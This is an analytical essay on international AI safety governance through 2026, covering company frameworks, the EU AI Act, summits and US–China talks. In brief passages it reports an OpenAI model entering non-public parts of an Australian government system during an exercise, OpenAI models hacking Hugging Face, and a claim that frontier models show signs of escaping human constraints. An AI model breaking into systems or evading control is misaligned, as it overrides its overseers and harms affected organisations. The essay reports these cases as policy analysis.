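Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Several of the frameworks came out in the week of the Paris summit. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. The other six had published no framework. They included the French company Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, whose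 model had drawn wide attention just before the summit, never signed.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. Eight set conditions for halting development, and nine for halting release. Most focused on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Only Naver and xAI listed loss of control by name, while Google DeepMind listed misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from those its makers intended. Of those three, only Google DeepMind had conditions for halting development. The companies had therefore promised least about loss of control, the danger most closely linked to extinction.

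Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low marks. They said this might be natural in such a young field, but found the promises so vague that an outsider often could not predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes paying outside reviewers to check whether companies keep their promises, and notes that Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to do so. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

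### A limit that did not hold

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the framework that had served as a model for the others. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had previously committed to pausing development and release if it could not have the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

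Few companies have a better claim to recognise the danger. The company's chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and it had bound itself to a rule for stopping. Yet it concluded that promising to stop was unwise unless others stopped too, as a state in the assurance game would. A sceptic could say that the company wanted to sell more powerful models and used this argument to justify doing so. Both explanations are probably partly true, and under either, a limit that one competitor accepts without assurance about its rivals is fragile.

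Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons that would also be problems for any treaty based on thresholds. First, some of the safeguards it had planned for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to put in place, such as protecting a model from theft by the best-equipped intelligence agencies. Second, telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

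Most of the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's study failed because they did not know where disaster began. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem. It had chosen its own threshold but still could not tell which side of it a model was on. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but wrote that its uncertainty was a weak basis for asking others to act.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

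The only treaty specifically on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (2024). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe may join its treaties. The Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States and the United Kingdom, which both signed on the day the treaty opened for signature in September 2024. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the day the leaders in Paris released their statement, but China has not signed.

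The Council of Europe's AI convention needs ratifications, not just signatures, to become binding. According to the law-journal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it needs five, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. So far only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

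Even if it were in force, the convention would do little to reduce the risk of extinction. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the convention's purpose is to protect human rights and democratic government, and it does not expressly regulate the AI market or the economics of the industry. It mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, the stage at which a dangerous model would first exist. It requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to each government.

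The convention also has a national security exemption, quoted in SecurityWeek, under which a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told the magazine that so many caveats raised serious questions about whether anyone could enforce the principles. A government that regards frontier AI as the key to military power could place much of its frontier AI work under this clause. The exemption therefore covers the activity in which a race between states would be most dangerous, which may be one reason so many governments could sign.

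### European law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to an enforceable limit. It grew out of product-safety law, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". A company that offers such a model in Europe must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

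A code of practice finished in July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it must always consider four dangers, including loss of control. In a passage METR quotes, the code also requires them to define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one the model has not reached. They must not go ahead with a model if they judge its risks unacceptable under their own criteria. A regulator can therefore ask signatories about much of what companies promised in Seoul. Mistral signed the code, although it had published no framework under the Seoul commitments.

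The companies still choose the tiers and decide what counts as acceptable, although the Commission can challenge them. The duties also apply only if a company puts its model on the European market. An American or Chinese company could build a far more dangerous system for its own use, or for its government, without offering it in Europe. Like the convention, the Act excludes AI used only for national security, according to a recital reproduced by EU Monitor.

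The EU AI Act is some evidence against the claim that states won't limit frontier AI unless they share a recognition of extinction risk. The Commission proposed the law in 2021, two years before the scientists' statement, mainly to protect safety and fundamental rights. Worry about extreme risks probably helped the rules on general-purpose models, since von der Leyen read out the statement during the negotiations. But 27 governments accepted binding conditions on the release of powerful models without agreeing that AI could kill everyone. The EU also did not need a rival's consent, since it could impose one rule on every company selling in its market, and it had few frontier companies of its own to hold back.

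### New Delhi

The United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 87 countries, including China and Russia, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Other totals are 86 countries in Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), 88 countries and organisations in Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and, later, 91 in the Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026).

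Many governments could agree to the declaration because it required almost nothing of them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in its few pages, and the words "safety" and "risk" never appear. In the paragraph on secure and trusted AI, the signatories recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of technical tools. The rest of the declaration covers access to computing power, AI in science, training for workers and energy efficiency. Dawn reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

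The two signatures on the Indian text help to explain the refusals in Paris. The text promises to respect national sovereignty and omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", the words that the American side had reportedly disliked. The American signature is consistent with those reports, although a year had passed and Washington may also have wanted to please India.

Britain's official reason for refusing to sign in Paris looks weaker in hindsight, because Britain later endorsed the Indian text, which is no clearer than the French one on global governance or national security. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, which makes it more likely that staying close to Washington was part of its motive in Paris.

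The New Delhi summit produced another joint declaration rather than checkable limits. The declaration had the most signatories of the four summits, but it contained much less about danger than Bletchley's, and the number of signatories does not measure cooperation.

### The United Nations

The UN has set up two bodies that could provide the shared understanding of AI's risks that Sunak said was missing before Bletchley. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity (CADE, 2026). According to IISD (2026), the panel warned in its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

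Five days later the Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva for the first time, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. Its purpose is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" (quoted in Digital Watch, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, 2026). The most frequent themes in the co-chairs' summary were closing the gap between rich and poor countries, building skills and infrastructure, and protecting human rights and children (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 2026).

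These are only talks, as their founders intended. The UN's climate panel made the science very hard to dispute, but emissions still rose. American officials have also opposed anything stronger. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

### What stronger proposals would do

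Days before Kratsios spoke, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 politicians and scientists, ten of them Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. One of the three organising groups was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. The call left the choice of lines to governments, but suggested banning AI that copies itself without human control, AI that designs biological weapons and the use of AI in nuclear warfare. It also proposed clear rules, strong enforcement and an independent body to carry them out.

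A red line on behaviour leaves most useful AI alone, and rivals may find it easier to accept than a cap on computing power. But it is harder to check, because someone has to establish what a model can do, and Anthropic's experience shows that this can be difficult. Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not agreed on any such red line.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon signed it. Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction, it asks for a specific limit. But it does not say how an inspector could tell a training run for superintelligence from one for an ordinary new model, or who would decide that a consensus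 existed.

Draft treaties propose such details. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an agreement led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, and companies had already used far more to train models then on sale. Countries would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, in monitored facilities.

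A calculation shows why the second limit is so low. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the cap, so inspectors could ignore anything smaller. But a data centre with 10,000 such chips would reach it in 28 hours. Inspectors could not safely lose sight of a large site for even two days, whereas a cap at California's level would give them almost four months. A stricter limit protects better against surprises but requires the sort of intrusive checking that rivals find hardest to accept.

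### The Manchester Compact

The most important government-backed proposal is British. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain presides over the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' risk management, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

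Before Bletchley, Sunak called loss of control one of the most unlikely cases. Burnham went further, saying the world might be approaching a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, in ways nobody can fully understand or guarantee to control. The government's AI Security Institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham had not said that AI could cause extinction, but his statement was the clearest official recognition of the danger of losing control that any British leader had given.

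The guardrails neither cap training nor set a condition for stopping. Independent checks on developers would be new at this level, and they could matter a great deal if they took place before release and the experts could see unreleased models. But inspecting a company would not reassure a rival government unless both governments received the results. The institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so much of this is still undecided.

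The G20 has some advantages over a summit of a hundred countries. It includes the United States, China and the EU, so it covers nearly all frontier development, and it can build on regular meetings of finance ministers and leaders. But it works by consensus and issues declarations, not treaties. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("'Coalition of the Willing' for AI", 2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. If such a coalition means going ahead without the United States or China, the Compact would leave out at least one of the two countries it most needs.

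### Do soft agreements harden?

Optimists treat promises and declarations as a first stage, because governments that disagree about rules can still agree on a general statement for officials to build on. When the Seoul commitments appeared, Bengio said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ozone protection followed this pattern, with binding cuts agreed two years after a convention that had none.

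There is evidence for this view in AI. Within two years of the Seoul summit, a promise with no penalty had become a legal duty in some of the most important jurisdictions. Anthropic credits the voluntary frameworks with informing the EU's code and laws in California and New York. California now requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a company can break the law by ignoring its own promises.

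The opposing view is that non-binding agreements take the place of binding ones. A government that has signed something can tell voters it is dealing with the problem, and a company that has published a framework can argue that it needs no regulator. The partial test ban eased public pressure in a similar way once it moved nuclear explosions underground. Britain, for example, intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the Compact turns out to be another declaration, seeking it will have delayed a law that could have bound companies in Britain.

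Burnham's order may still be sensible, because a strict national law could push developers elsewhere without making anyone safer, but it might also be an excuse.

The commitments that have become law so far are also narrower than the optimists' account suggests. Legislators have required companies to publish and follow a framework, but have let them choose most of the thresholds. None of these laws includes the promise to "not develop or deploy" above a common threshold. In their joint statements, states have mostly moved the other way, from a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley to a declaration in New Delhi that never mentions risk.

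The two records probably differ because of who can make the rule. A legislature can require every company in its market to do the same thing, so no company has to trust its competitors. Nobody can do that for the United States and China, which would have to bind themselves and each other. Voluntary commitments have become binding where such an authority already existed, which gives little reason to expect the same between the two states that matter most, unless they find another source of assurance.

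## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. By the autumn, AI developers were talking about extinction far more openly than delegates had in Paris, and some had slowed their own work. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI and promised to warn each other about serious incidents, but they accepted no limit on what either country may build. According to the Americans, they also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions.

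### The September warnings

Much of the alarm came from inside the industry, in the weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. An Anthropic researcher resigned over what he considered reckless safety risks, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A senior safety researcher at the company put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade at 10%. That month Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown of Anthropic's AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company was scaling back too.

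A company gives something up by slowing down, so these announcements are better evidence that awareness can produce restraint than a signature on a declaration. They are also surprising, because in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, partly because it saw no sense in being the only company to make such a promise while competitors raced ahead.

But both companies acted voluntarily and could speed up again at any time. Amodei also pointed out that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Altman wrote that no amount of "American competitive pressure" should justify recklessness, which leaves open whether pressure from China could. A sceptic like Vance might suspect both men of seeking rules that favour large companies, although slowing down would be costly for their own companies.

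*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on 23 September Amodei and Altman told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways to verify compliance, and finally a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again, which undercuts the industry's usual argument that nobody can leave the race.

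Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models, warned the council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer. When his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Pakistan's foreign minister wanted people to keep control over AI, but Pakistan also warned that safety must not become an excuse for denying countries technology. Roytburg took this as a criticism of American controls on chip exports.

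A diplomat could have left that meeting convinced that AI was dangerous but unsure whether to favor building fewer powerful models or sharing them more widely.

### What the two presidents said

Trump's statements give much less support to the idea that leaders had recognised the danger. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his talks with Xi, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same view and that the Department of Justice was the United States' guardrail.

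By early November, Trump had softened. He said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Accepting guardrails implies accepting that AI poses some risk, but he did not say that the risk was extinction, and his condition about China keeps a race going.

Xi was more consistent. At the White House in September he said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control", and he repeated the point in November. Roytburg thought the September remark echoed speeches at the Security Council the day before, where Yoshua Bengio had called for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". But Xi had used almost the same words when he launched his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, so they reflect a position his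 government has held for three years and are poor evidence that anything in 2026 had newly frightened him. "Human control" is also a broad phrase that could refer to an officer approving a missile strike, a censor deciding what a chatbot may write, or engineers keeping control of a system smarter than they are.

The clearest Chinese warning came from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which published an essay in November called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating pace, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.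 The journal would probably not have printed this claim if the leadership found it embarrassing, but Xi has not made it himself.

Far more people warned of extinction risk from AI in 2026 than before the Paris summit, and some of them had real influence. It is less clear that the American and Chinese governments were any closer to a shared recognition of that risk. A Chinese official trying to judge whether Washington accepted the danger could find evidence for it in Amodei's speech and against it in the president's "hoax" remark.

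### Three meetings, two sets of accounts

Each government published its own account of the meetings, and the accounts differ most where the subject is most sensitive.

| Meeting | What American officials reported about AI | What China reported about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | An agreement to hold talks | An agreement to launch a dialogue between the two governments |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", meeting next by November, and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue", meeting next in November, and a channel for incidents |
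| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans must be involved in major military decisions | Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for human control |

Trump's trip to Beijing in May was the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that four days after the trip ended, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed on an AI dialogue, which Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had already announced. The ministry said the reason was that the two leading AI powers should promote the technology's development and improve its governance, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. It did not cite any particular danger as a reason.

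American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Experts from the two countries kept talking when officials were not. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes an unofficial meeting in Dubai in November 2025, where more than 30 participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control". In August 2026, Chinese officials and scholars met an American delegation in Beijing with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). "Track 1.5" talks include both officials and private experts.

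The official dialogue began in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round. Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

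Trump and Xi approved the idea that week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel as the seventh of eight results. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

The White House described the same AI agreement, but said that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two versions, which are nearly identical apart from the name and the date of the next meeting. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for the kind of machine Bostrom wrote about, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not necessarily about losing control of a superintelligence.

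Both versions describe the dialogue's subject as "risks and benefits". At Bletchley in 2023, the two governments had endorsed a warning of serious, even catastrophic, harm. The wording they published in September 2026 was vaguer about the danger, although they had agreed to do more about it.

In a speech on 10 November, before the meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the purpose of the dialogue was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before their release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Exchanging testing methods is the closest that either government came in 2026 to the work on thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul, but each country would still decide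 for itself what to do with a model that failed.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements. A promise covering all major military actions would go well beyond what Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, which was that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

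The Chinese account contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's version, but it is one leader's proposal, not a joint commitment. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued the same day would have been an obvious place for a shared promise on military AI, but Croucher lists its main subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. Beijing may have accepted the principle and seen no need to announce it, or Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as an agreement.

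### What the two governments left open

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident, or what either government should do after an alert. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) had noted two months earlier that the definition of an incident was unclear.

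Defining an incident is hard. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. Because the case involved an American model and an Australian system, and apparently did little harm, it is doubtful that Washington would have had to tell Beijing. But a government worried about loss of control would want to hear about a model breaking into a government system during an exercise, because it is an early sign of that risk.

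Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack. The criteria affect how much each side can learn from a notice. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company shuts down an American port, and the president initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If Beijing reports every accident and passes off one attack in five as an accident, a notice raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 83% (0.5 ÷ 0.6), while the absence of a notice means it was an attack.

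If Beijing reported only half of its accidents, because officials thought the others too minor or did not notice them in time, there would still be a 38% chance (0.25 ÷ 0.65) that the shutdown was an accident when the president heard nothing. A badly defined channel could therefore be more dangerous than none if leaders took silence as proof of an attack. If Beijing passed off every attack as an accident, the president could learn nothing from its notices.

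The agreement on military AI has similar gaps. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major" actions. The first phrase would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch a campaign. Neither side has explained how the arrangement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* nine days after the meeting. Compliance would also be extremely hard to check. An inspector who watched an officer approve a strike could not tell whether the officer had weighed the decision or simply accepted the software's recommendation, and the army could remove the approval step after the inspector left.

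It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue, due in November, took place. If it did, it received little attention. Neither government had announced a separate date by 17 November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the Americans may count the presidents' conversation there as the exchange, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a round of the dialogue.

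### What did not change

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. The two positions do differ, but Xi risks little by calling for control in general terms when he can expect Trump to refuse anything specific.

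The contest over chips also continued. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The most advanced chip that China could still buy under licence was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. Bessent said that China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If that industry catches up, an agreement to limit training will be harder to check, because inspectors could no longer use foreign sales records to estimate how many chips China has.

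Bessent saw no tension between the military agreement and the race. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He may be right that two countries can compete and still keep humans in charge of their weapons. But he was reasoning as Vance did with the sabre, that the more dangerous a technology is, the stronger the reason to hold the better version of it.

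### Why the talks began

Fear of extinction is one possible explanation of the talks. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the September talks, attributed AI's place at the top of the agenda to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. The timing of the warnings fits this account of September, but they cannot explain why the process began, because the presidents had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue. The account also fits poorly with Trump's dismissal of the danger on the day the article appeared, although he could have responded to other people's fear without sharing it. The company leaders who had spoken at the UN came from an industry he wanted to please, and Altman attended the state dinner for Xi, as did the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

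Fear of cyberattack or military accident fits the agreements better. An alert channel, a memorandum on crisis communication and a rule about humans in military decisions would all help to stop a malfunction or misunderstanding from starting a conflict, but none of them would slow the development of more capable systems. The hacking of Hugging Face had also given both governments a recent example of an AI incident that crossed from one organisation's systems into another's. Governments can fear such incidents without believing that AI could cause extinction. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis for much the same reason, while continuing to build weapons.

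However, exchanging ways to test models before release would address loss of control more than military accidents, and a government that feared extinction would also want early warning of incidents. The agreements therefore make the narrower fear more likely, but they do not rule out the wider one.

Trade bargaining explains the setting of the dialogue, which began under the trade mechanism and was led by the officials who negotiate tariffs. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, and talking about safety may have been an easy way to earn goodwill. The two governments also had a trade truce to protect, which they have extended to 10 January 2027. Yet if Xi was offering cooperation on AI only in return for chips, he had good reason to withdraw the offer when Washington tightened the controls in November. Three days later, Xi called for closer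 coordination on AI. He may have been willing to wait for the chips. Bessent and He Lifeng may have taken on the AI dialogue because they already had a working relationship.

Public pressure probably mattered more in Washington than in Beijing. ABC News reported that public concern about catastrophic risk had been growing before the September summit, and Trump's remark about guardrails came around the time of the midterm elections, in which his party lost control of Congress. Xi faces no similar vote, but he does have an audience abroad. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and being seen as the responsible power helps it recruit more. Trump could have spoken warmly about safety because of pressure at home, and Xi because of ambition abroad, without either being afraid of AI.

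These motives can operate together, and the public record is not enough to separate them fully. The evidence that either president acted because he feared extinction is the weakest. The evidence for worry about cyberattacks and accidents is stronger, since officials named those dangers and designed the measures around them. The company leaders and scientists may have moved AI up the agenda of a meeting that trade had already made necessary.

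### A first step or a substitute

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it very hard for them to take aggressive action together. Other analysts ABC consulted also thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported similar doubts that the Shenzhen meetings would change the dispute over AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, suggested in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that both governments might prefer to build trust by starting with something easier, such as farm trade. That trust may not carry over to AI, because China's promised soybean purchases can be checked against customs records,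 while there is no comparable way to check whether either country has trained a forbidden model.

Others thought the modest results were more important than they looked. Analysts cited in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the AI channel would matter more in the long run than the extension of the tariff truce. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. An article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai had already welcomed the May meeting for bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

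Between these positions, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argued in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that they still had plenty to discuss. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even those.

Chan's suggestion would be an easy way to test the optimists' case. If the two governments shared methods for detecting deception in AI models, both would gain some safety without having to trust each other's promises, even if both kept racing. But neither could be sure that the other had stopped. That would require a way to verify each other's commitments, the second item on Amodei's list, which neither government has proposed.

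Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where the tariff cuts and the trade truce are up for decision. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency and hopes to win both countries' support for its Manchester Compact.
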